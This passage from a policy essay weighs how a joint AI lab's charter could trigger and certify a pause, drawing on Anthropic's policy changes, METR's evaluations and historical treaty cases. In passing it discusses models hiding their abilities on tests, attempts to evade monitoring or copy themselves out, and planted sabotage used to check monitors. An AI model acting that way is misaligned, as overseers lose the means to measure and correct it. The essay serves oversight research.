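Some people outside Anthropic had understood the policy as a promise to stop. Critics said that employees had repeatedly described it to them that way, and that some people had chosen careers partly because they believed it. In the critics' view, a promise that a company can rewrite whenever it wants is not a commitment.

Karnofsky replied that rewriting the policy took a year of effort, so Anthropic couldn't really change it whenever it wanted. He also said that the aim had never been for one company to pause alone, and that earlier writing on the idea included escape clauses. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression.

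Their other criticisms are more practical. Under the old commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic admitted that the risk was too high but defended the release would get much less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic could also have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it released models above a certain level. They also argue that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

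Even so, they became more positive about the policy as they studied it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think honesty about that is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover both public models and those that only Anthropic's staff can use.

The changes look much like time inconsistency. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and the company withdrew the promise as that date approached. But an honest change of mind would look much the same from outside. One way to tell them apart is to check whether every change makes it easier to continue work. Most of the changes to the pause did, but the company also accepted more reporting and more outside review.

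### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, this can happen if AI plausibly doubles the rate at which capabilities improve. Because progress multiplies, the policy counts a doubled rate as two years' growth in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 2 × 9 = 18.

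In August, Anthropic's Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a private version of the report, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

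METR also published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. After reading only the public version, Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. If a charter had required a pause at exactly 2, the members could have argued for months about a difference of 0.03.

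According to Zinner, Anthropic said in a 10 November filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. It explained that much of its evidence lags behind the research it describes. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

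Nothing had to stop as a result. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". This roughly fits Karnofsky's argument, because a company that no longer faces a pause should find it easier to admit that it has crossed a line. But the support is weak, because the admission could have other explanations. The models had improved a lot since February, METR had just published its findings, and American law penalises companies that mislead investors in a filing like this one.

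### Pauses without a threshold

The companies that stopped work in 2026 did so without a numerical trigger. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach. The breach was more obvious than a test score, but some of the harm had already happened by the time OpenAI paused.

When Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining on 30 November, it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

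Supporters of discretion can point out that Anthropic stopped without waiting for its competitors, nine months after it removed its promise to stop. It could also choose which work to stop and for how long, and a threshold written in 2023 would probably have been a poor guide to both decisions.

But the pause was also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about half a day at most for each week of delay. Other research can continue while one training run waits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the delay doesn't seem to have hurt investors either. A company's willingness to accept a pause this small is weak evidence that it would accept one that seriously hurt its research or finances.

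Discretionary pauses are also hard to predict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's first filing in October that it wouldn't slow down on its own, apart from hosting outside evaluators. It slowed down a month later, and rivals that wanted to hold back in return couldn't have planned for that.

Outsiders also cannot tell what would make Anthropic stop for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei gives no test for this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if developers do their jobs, without really arguing for it.

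OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level at which the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That is closer to an automatic trigger than Anthropic's current policy, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, focuses on reviewing safety cases before release and before some large-scale internal use.

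### If the lab had no rivals

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause would largely disappear in a joint lab with a monopoly on advanced AI. Anthropic's policy supports this, since the company still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. That reason would apply again if members suspected each other of running secret programmes at home, or if the lab had open competitors, as MacAskill's proposed lab would. A charter could follow Anthropic's appendix and make the pause conditional on the lab's lead. The members shouldn't judge that lead themselves, though, because those who wanted to continue would always think a rival was close behind.

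States could also help with safeguards that are too difficult for one company, since they have the security agencies that RAND thinks the highest security level would require. According to Anthropic's policy, governments under a common safety regime wouldn't need to count as threats to each other's model weights. But a lab with a monopoly would be the most attractive target for everyone outside it. Government help also wouldn't solve the scientific problem of showing that a very capable model has the aims its makers intended.

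Most of the ambiguity would remain because models are hard to test, but competition makes it worse. Anthropic's laboratory trial fell behind partly because developers kept building new models while it was running. A monopoly could wait for the results before training its next model, which would give the members better evidence than any company has now. They would still need a rule for unclear results.

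Pressure on the people who assess risk would probably remain too. Without rivals, the lab would lose less from a pause, so assessors would have less reason to avoid one. But members would still have other reasons to want the work to continue. The problem at Anthropic was that the company judging the threshold would also have suffered from the pause. A joint lab could more easily assign that judgment to people who wouldn't suffer from a pause.

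Karnofsky hopes that companies will improve their Risk Reports because outsiders can compare them. If a joint lab had a monopoly, there would be no competitor's report to compare with its own, so its members would need another way to discover that its tests were poor.

Anthropic's experience also clarifies a tradeoff the joint lab's founders would face. If crossing a threshold has severe consequences, assessors have a reason to deny it, but if the consequences are mild, an honest finding may change very little. One compromise is a pause that ends automatically after perhaps two weeks unless stronger evidence justifies extending it. Assessors would have less reason to hide a crossing, and the lab would still have to stop.

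## Which measurement should set off the pause?

Anthropic tied its pause to what its models could do, but often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. A joint lab's charter could use a different measurement. The table compares five candidates, each with a sample clause. The 1% limit comes from the AI Futures Project and the doubling from Anthropic's current policy. The other numbers are illustrations.

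| Measurement | The laboratory shall pause... | When the warning comes | Easiest way to game it | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Before training | Get more ability from the same compute | Little |
| Capability score | when a model completes half of the Annex B hacking tasks | During or after training | Test half-heartedly | Some, over tasks and effort |
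| Speed-up of AI research | when AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Late, because much of the evidence lags | Change how staff record AI's share of the work | A lot |
| Estimated risk | when next month's work carries more than a 1% chance of catastrophe | Before the work, if the estimate is right | Press the assessors for a lower number | Almost total |
| Incidents | after models try to evade monitoring three times in ninety days | After something has gone wrong | Look less hard for incidents | Some, over what counts |

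Training compute is the easiest of these measurements to certify but tracks danger least well, while the opposite is true of a risk estimate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) call this trade-off the specification problem in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 AI researchers. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

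The same trade-off shapes four options that the AI Futures Project proposed in August for slowing American AI companies:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their models.
2. They resume, but with the fixed shares of computing power described earlier for customers and published safety research.
3. Instead of keeping to those shares, they use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
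4. They keep their estimated risk of catastrophe below a limit.

The project would start with the simplest option and work towards the last, which it considers best if a government can carry it out well.

### Counting computation

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer attention. The EU's AI Act uses it this way. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to stop.

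One reason not to rely on compute for more than this is that the count covers only training. A model can often do more if it gets more computing power while it works on a task, so the lab could stay under the limit and still end up with a more dangerous system. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same amount of training compute.

Limits on how developers divide their computing power have a similar weakness. Under the second option, a customer could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying it. The project also found that fixed shares provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although a slowdown would be more valuable later.

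### How far a test score can move

A capability score tracks the danger more closely. Koessler and colleagues suggested using it as the main trigger for extra safety measures, including pauses. But elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, can change the score a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an older result in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a programming test with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. If a charter required a pause at 50%, only the high-elicitation score would have triggered it.

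McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute measured part of this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models far more computing power per task than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by about 8 percentage points when the models got no feedback, and by about 15 when they were told whether each answer was right. Hackers usually get that kind of feedback, because they can see whether they have broken in.

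The gains varied a lot between tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test whose usual token limit is already large, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. But all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so testers couldn't tell how high the scores would have gone. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate their abilities more than those of older models.

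A charter could fix the testers' effort, for example at five attempts of 50 million tokens each. That would make the score easier to certify, but attackers might put in more effort. The charter could instead require testers to match the effort of likely attackers, which is one of the standards that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses to grade companies. Somebody would then have to estimate how much effort attackers could put in.

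A safety margin is simpler. If founders fear a model that can complete 50% of the tasks, and more effort from testers could plausibly raise its score by 12 percentage points, they should set the threshold at 38%. The lab would sometimes pause too early, but testers wouldn't have to find the model's true limit.

Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 language tests were saturated. A saturated test can still start a pause, since a model only has to cross the threshold once. It is much less useful for deciding when to restart, because it can't distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it.

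Keeping the questions secret made little difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 tests had secret questions. Tests that experts put together took longer to saturate. Secret questions may still be worth having, because the lab can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately underperform. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that results might then not reflect how a model behaves in normal use. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, three models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested they suspected a test. This is only a correlation, and suspicion didn't appear to affect outcomes systematically. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training a model further on the tested tasks and checking the company's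 research for signs that it had taught the model to hide its ability.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

A faster pace of AI research is a warning about many dangers at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers whether AI could compress years of advances into months, which would leave little time to develop tests or safeguards for each new ability. A trigger based on the pace of research could set off a pause even when nobody had thought to test for the danger.

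It is hard to decide what to count. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Yet in August, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Both can be true, since much of the extra code may make little difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that developers may need more automation just to keep up their current pace.

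AI's share of the work is no easier to define. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. A clause requiring a pause once AI led half of the work would not yet have taken effect, but one that counted collaboration would have.

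In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking several signs together, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget is spent on computing instead of staff. That would make it harder to manipulate the result by changing one definition. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold in its own published figures that would trigger limits, and most of the data would come from the lab itself.

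Under the AI Futures Project's third option, labs could use a model for AI research only once it was nine months old, so no one would have to measure the speed-up. An auditor would check when a model finished training and whether anyone was using it for AI research. The faster AI advances, the further a nine-month-old model lags behind the newest one, so the rule would slow research most when progress is fastest. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research. In November, Amodei included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation, and a law based on that principle would face similar problems of definition.

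Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing the staff instead. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. This tests whether people still understand what they are building, but a team could understand a model that is dangerous. The test would work better as an additional check than as the lab's main trigger.

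### A 1% chance of catastrophe each month

The fourth option is a limit on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from a company's work over a coming period, and regulators would take a weighted average. The AI Futures Project gave 1% a month as an example of a limit and derived it roughly as follows:

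- Going at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, over a year and a half, would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover.
- Limits on risk might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.
- If three companies share the risk, each can run about 1% a month.

A joint lab couldn't simply copy the number. If the monthly risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk for 17 months create a total risk of

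1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

but a single lab with a monopoly would create 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. The founders would therefore need to agree on a total risk and a period before choosing a monthly limit.

Either total is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and an AI accident would be far worse.

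The AI Futures Project considers risk a better target because a developer can reduce it without slowing down. For example, a safer way of building AI might need ten times as much computing power. Using it would lower the lab's estimated risk, but the lab would gain nothing from it under a limit on compute. A risk limit would also give the lab a reason to immediately withdraw a model that staff caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor.

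But the project also thinks a risk limit is easier to abuse. Developers would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove, whereas a false record of computing use is easier to expose.

In a joint lab, members could regain much of their discretion by influencing who the assessors were or how the lab combined their estimates. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is 1.9%, and the lab must pause. The median is 0.5%, so the lab would continue under a rule that used the median.

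Koessler and colleagues suggested dividing a risk into steps, such as obtaining a biological weapon and releasing it, and asking different people to estimate the probability of each. This would make it harder for any one assessor to aim for a convenient overall figure. But a small bias shared by all the assessors would compound across the steps. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is about 3%. If every assessor says 40% instead, the estimate falls to about 1%.

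They therefore recommended using estimates of risk mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose the founders will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Experts estimate the risk at 1 in 50,000 for a model that completes 30% of a set of biology tasks and 1 in 5,000 for one that completes 60%. The founders would then set the pause to trigger at a score between 30% and 60%. The estimates might still be wrong, but the experts would have made them before anyone knew which model the pause would stop.

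At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, and 27 countries and the EU said they intended to do the same. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk and advises including safety margins. Most of the thresholds are expressed in words, not numbers. For weapons of mass destruction, the threshold is a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. A charter would need to turn "substantially" into a number, or the certifier would have to decide what it meant.

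Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause. The AI Futures Project gives a specific number, 1%, but only as a proposal.

### Waiting for an incident

An incident is the most convincing evidence, since nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic. But the AI Futures Project rejects relying on hindsight to control existential risk, because a single failure could be irreversible. An incident trigger therefore has to respond to near misses, such as a model's failed attempt to copy itself out of the data centre.

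A trigger that counts near misses penalises good monitoring. Suppose the models at each of two labs make ten attempts to evade monitoring in ninety days. One lab catches eight and must pause, while the other catches two and keeps working. Managers who wanted to avoid a pause could spend less on monitoring.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a developer tells an AI system to sabotage the developer's research and checks whether the monitoring notices. A joint lab could use the results to correct its count of sabotage attempts. If monitors caught only two of ten planted attempts, detecting two real attempts would suggest that about ten had occurred. The correction would be rough, especially if real attempts were better hidden than planted ones.

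### Combining several measurements

Suppose a lab uses three measurements with independent errors. Each detects 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 100 models, of which ten are dangerous.

| The lab pauses if... | Missed crossings among 10 dangerous models | False alarms among 90 safe models |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen measurement passes its threshold | 2.0 | 9.0 |
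| Any of the three does | 0.1 | 24.4 |
| At least two do | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| All three do | 4.9 | 0.1 |

Requiring two of the three measurements to agree misses fewer dangerous models and stops fewer safe ones than relying on a single measurement. Pausing on any of the three catches almost every dangerous model but also stops the lab for about a quarter of the safe ones. It is better than requiring two only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 23 times as bad as pausing needlessly. That seems likely for a possible catastrophe, but not for moderate dangers. Requiring all three misses nearly half of the dangerous models, which is hard to justify for any serious danger.

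The errors probably won't be independent. If one in ten dangerous models could hide its abilities from all three measurements, the lab would miss at least a tenth of dangerous models, however it combined the results. Founders should therefore choose measurements that fail for different reasons. A model that deliberately does badly on a hacking test may also do badly on a biology test, but it can't change the number of operations used to train it.

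The rule also affects who can manipulate the result. If the charter requires all three measurements to pass their thresholds, someone who wants to keep working has to suppress only one. If any one is enough, someone who wants to stop the lab has to inflate only one.

Using compute as a filter is also a form of "all of", because testers never examine a model below the threshold, however dangerous it is. The threshold should therefore be low, since a false alarm at that stage only leads to some unnecessary testing.

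A charter could also base the length of the pause on the number of warnings. One measurement over its threshold could pause work for two weeks, and a second could make the pause open-ended. In the example, about 24 of the 90 safe models would cause a pause of at least two weeks, but only two or three would cause an open-ended one. Almost all of the dangerous models would pause work for at least two weeks, giving testers time to look for a second warning.

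## Who certifies that a threshold has been crossed?

Whichever measurement a charter uses, the lab won't stop until an authorized certifier finds that a model has crossed the threshold. The certifier gains much of the discretion that an automatic trigger takes away from the voters.

Suppose a model completes 52 of the 100 hacking tasks in the invented clause, which requires a pause at 50. During four of those 52, a tester restarted a machine that had crashed. If a restart counts as human help, the score is 48 and training continues. If it doesn't, the lab stops for at least ninety days. The council has no vote on this, and the charter doesn't mention restarts. The Supreme Court found in *Bowsher v. Synar* that even the American deficit law left its certifier room for judgement, though it seemed to need only arithmetic.

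### Six possible certifiers

| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Speed | Independence from members | Who could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's safety staff | Full | High | Hours | Moderate | Managers, and colleagues whose work would stop |
| The lab's director | Full | Depends on advisers | Hours | Low, if members can dismiss the director | Members, and anyone waiting for the next model |
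| A standing expert panel | Whatever the charter grants | High | Days | High, with long fixed terms | Governments that nominate its members |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the lab agrees to | High, but few people have it | Days if they already work in the lab, otherwise weeks | High, if members don't control their pay | The lab, which can refuse to renew their access |
| Inspectors from member states | Good, if the treaty requires it | Varies by country | Days, if they consult their capitals | None | Their own governments |
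| A court-like body | Whatever the parties submit | Law, with hired experts for AI | Months | High | Hardly anyone, once judges have taken office |

The lab's safety staff will usually be the first to know that a threshold has been crossed, which is a good reason to let them stop a run for an hour. But a longer pause would stop their colleagues' work, so they could feel pressure not to certify a crossing. Anthropic's assessors felt that kind of pressure even under a policy their company had written for itself.

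If inspectors take instructions from their governments, certification becomes another council vote. Such inspectors would be more useful for checking facts where instructions could do little to change the finding, such as how many operations a data centre has run.

A court would be the hardest to influence, but it works too slowly. The European Court of Justice took about five and a half months to rule on the French and German deficits, while the lab's example training run takes a week. A court could instead check afterwards whether the certifier had followed the charter, while the lab stayed stopped.

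The best arrangement is probably for evaluators who work in the lab every day to gather the evidence, and for a panel that doesn't depend on the lab for access or pay to decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

### When the experts are split

At the World Health Organization, a committee of experts advises on whether an outbreak is an international emergency, but the Director-General makes the final decision.

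On 22 January 2020 the committee expressed "divergent views" about the new coronavirus, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). The chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that half of its members wanted to declare an emergency, according to Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*. The committee met again the next day, when China had 557 confirmed cases, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency.

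A week later, on 30 January, the committee agreed that the outbreak now met the criteria for an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day. By then China had confirmed more than 7,700 cases, about fourteen times as many as a week earlier.

Tedros could have declared the emergency on 23 January despite the split. In July 2022 he did so for mpox, although nine of the fifteen advisers who gave a view opposed it. No one could have predicted either decision from the rules alone. So if a lab's director has the final say, the charter should specify what happens when the panel is divided.

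The effect of the lost week is hard to judge, because governments were free to ignore the declaration and many did little after it. A week's delay would matter more at a lab whose operator had to obey the finding. The committee also complained that it could only choose between an emergency and no emergency, and suggested an intermediate level of alert. A lab with a lower threshold for reporting and a higher one for pausing would already have something similar.

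### How silence can defeat a trigger

American law has long barred most aid to a government after a military coup removes the country's elected leader. On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, and the Obama administration didn't want to lose its influence there.

In late July, officials told Congress that the law didn't require them to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that they wouldn't. The aid cut-off therefore never applied. In October the administration chose to hold back some weapons and money anyway, but it reversed most of that decision in 2015.

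The law set a threshold and a consequence, but it didn't require anyone to make a finding by a certain date. The administration didn't even have to deny that there had been a coup. Making no finding leaves outsiders with much less to disprove than a false finding, which can embarrass the certifier when the facts come out.

An earlier law on aid to Pakistan worked the other way round, stopping the aid if the President did nothing. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, codified at *22 USC 2375*, Pakistan could receive no military aid unless the President certified in writing, during the same fiscal year, that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of it getting one.

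President George H. W. Bush's *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* made both statements in a single sentence on 5 October 1989. In October 1990 he could not certify again, and the ban took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). The ban held up arms deliveries, and Senator Larry Pressler noted in a June 1995 speech in the Congressional Record that Pakistan was still waiting for 28 F-16 fighter aircraft it had ordered.

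But presidents had certified every year until then, and American officials later admitted that by 1989 Pakistan had probably crossed some of the red lines earlier administrations had drawn. The wording made it easier to certify, because a country that has all the parts of a bomb but hasn't put them together arguably doesn't "possess" one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* points out that one of the two certifications was about a fact and the other required a judgement, and argues that the amendment actually favoured continued aid.

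Washington had also needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Those troops left in February 1989, and the President stopped certifying the following year. The timing fits the suspicion that the certifications depended partly on how useful Pakistan was, but it doesn't prove it, because Pakistan's nuclear programme was also advancing.

The two laws failed in different ways. In Egypt's case, the certifier could avoid the consequence by doing nothing. In Pakistan's, doing nothing would have stopped the aid, so presidents who wanted to continue it had to sign a statement each year, and they interpreted the facts in a way that let them sign. Pakistan's arrangement is still better for a pause clause, because it eventually took effect and left a signed record that critics could compare with the evidence.

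### Giving the certifier a deadline

A drafter can prevent the Egyptian problem with a few lines (again invented):

> Within forty-eight hours of receiving a test report, the Panel shall find in writing, with reasons, either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not. If the Panel makes neither finding in that time, the model shall be deemed to have crossed it.

The first sentence requires a decision by a deadline. The second counts the threshold as crossed if no decision is made by then. A similar rule in European merger law favours the companies, because a merger counts as approved if the European Commission misses its deadline for deciding on it.

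Forty-eight hours is short, but if testers report on the third day of the week-long training run, a panel with seven days to decide could wait until the run had finished. The charter could allow more time if it stopped the run while the panel deliberated.

The clause still has a gap, because the deadline starts only when the panel receives a test report. A lab that wanted to keep working could test late or send a report with half the data missing. The charter should require tests at fixed points in training and treat a missing or incomplete report the same way as a missing finding.

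Counting silence as a crossing also gives some people a reason to keep the panel silent. Panel members who wanted a pause but couldn't justify one could stay away from the meeting. A government with its own national programme could refuse to fill empty seats until the panel was too small to act. To limit this, the charter could keep panel members in office until someone replaced them and appoint substitutes in advance. It could also limit the pause after a deemed crossing to two weeks and reserve the ninety-day pause for a reasoned finding.

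A panel can deliver its finding on time and in writing and still wrongly conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Whether it reaches the right conclusion depends on who sits on the panel and what information they can see.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, the closest anyone has come to testing the certifier's role. Amodei proposed this arrangement in September as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

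In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic became the first to announce employee-like access for a team from METR, and said it wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. The six METR employees have company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories it set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

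OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
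| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

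Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

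Critics think these terms leave out too much. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also said in September that there were no standards for access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for such work.

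### What METR could find in eleven weeks

METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic gives some idea of what a certifier could do with good access. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

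If a charter had set the threshold at 2, this team could not have given a confident answer, and it would have missed a forty-eight-hour deadline by more than ten weeks. A team permanently in the lab could work faster because it wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. But more access wouldn't remove the uncertainty, which Anthropic's researchers share.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. This may be enough for a certifier, because publishing the finding matters more for a pause than publishing the proof, although outsiders would have to take the finding on trust.

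Letting the lab write the public version is riskier. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two, but in the private version it said the true figure could plausibly be above two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The first two complaints are fair, but METR did publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic, and within a week the company declared that it had met its threshold. The third is more serious for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. METR can only write a report, whereas a bank supervisor can go to a regulator with the legal power to order a bank to stop what it is doing. *Principles for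 Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) raises a similar worry about Apollo's own profession, warning that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

### Turning evaluators into certifiers

To give an evaluator's finding legal effect, a joint lab's charter would have to change most of these terms:

- **Effect:** the data centre's operator must stop the run when it receives the finding, without waiting for the director or the council to approve.
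- **Access:** evaluators can see every model, including those the lab uses only internally, and can talk to any employee. At OpenAI, the company decides on each request.
- **Staff:** the certifier chooses its own people. Governments may reject someone on security grounds, but they have to give reasons to a court or a similar body.
- **Secrecy:** the lab can ask for redactions in the public report, but not in the version for the panel, and a dispute over redactions can't delay the finding.
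- **Money and tenure:** the charter fixes the budget and the terms of office for several years.
- **Legal standing:** each country that hosts a data centre passes a law recognising the finding before the lab opens.

Apollo's rule about employees needs particular care. If the lab had to confirm what its staff told the certifier, it could block evidence by not answering, much as the American government avoided the question about Egypt. A charter could let the panel rely on any statement the lab does not dispute within a day.

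Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Governments may be able to copy it, but Anthropic would be designing a check on itself, and a company has less reason than a treaty's drafters to want evaluators who can stop its work.

### How many votes out of seven

A panel also needs a voting rule. Suppose seven experts vote on whether a model has crossed the threshold. When it has, each of them votes "crossed" with a probability of 80%. When it hasn't, each does so by mistake with a probability of 20%. If they make their errors independently, the chance that at least k of them vote "crossed" is

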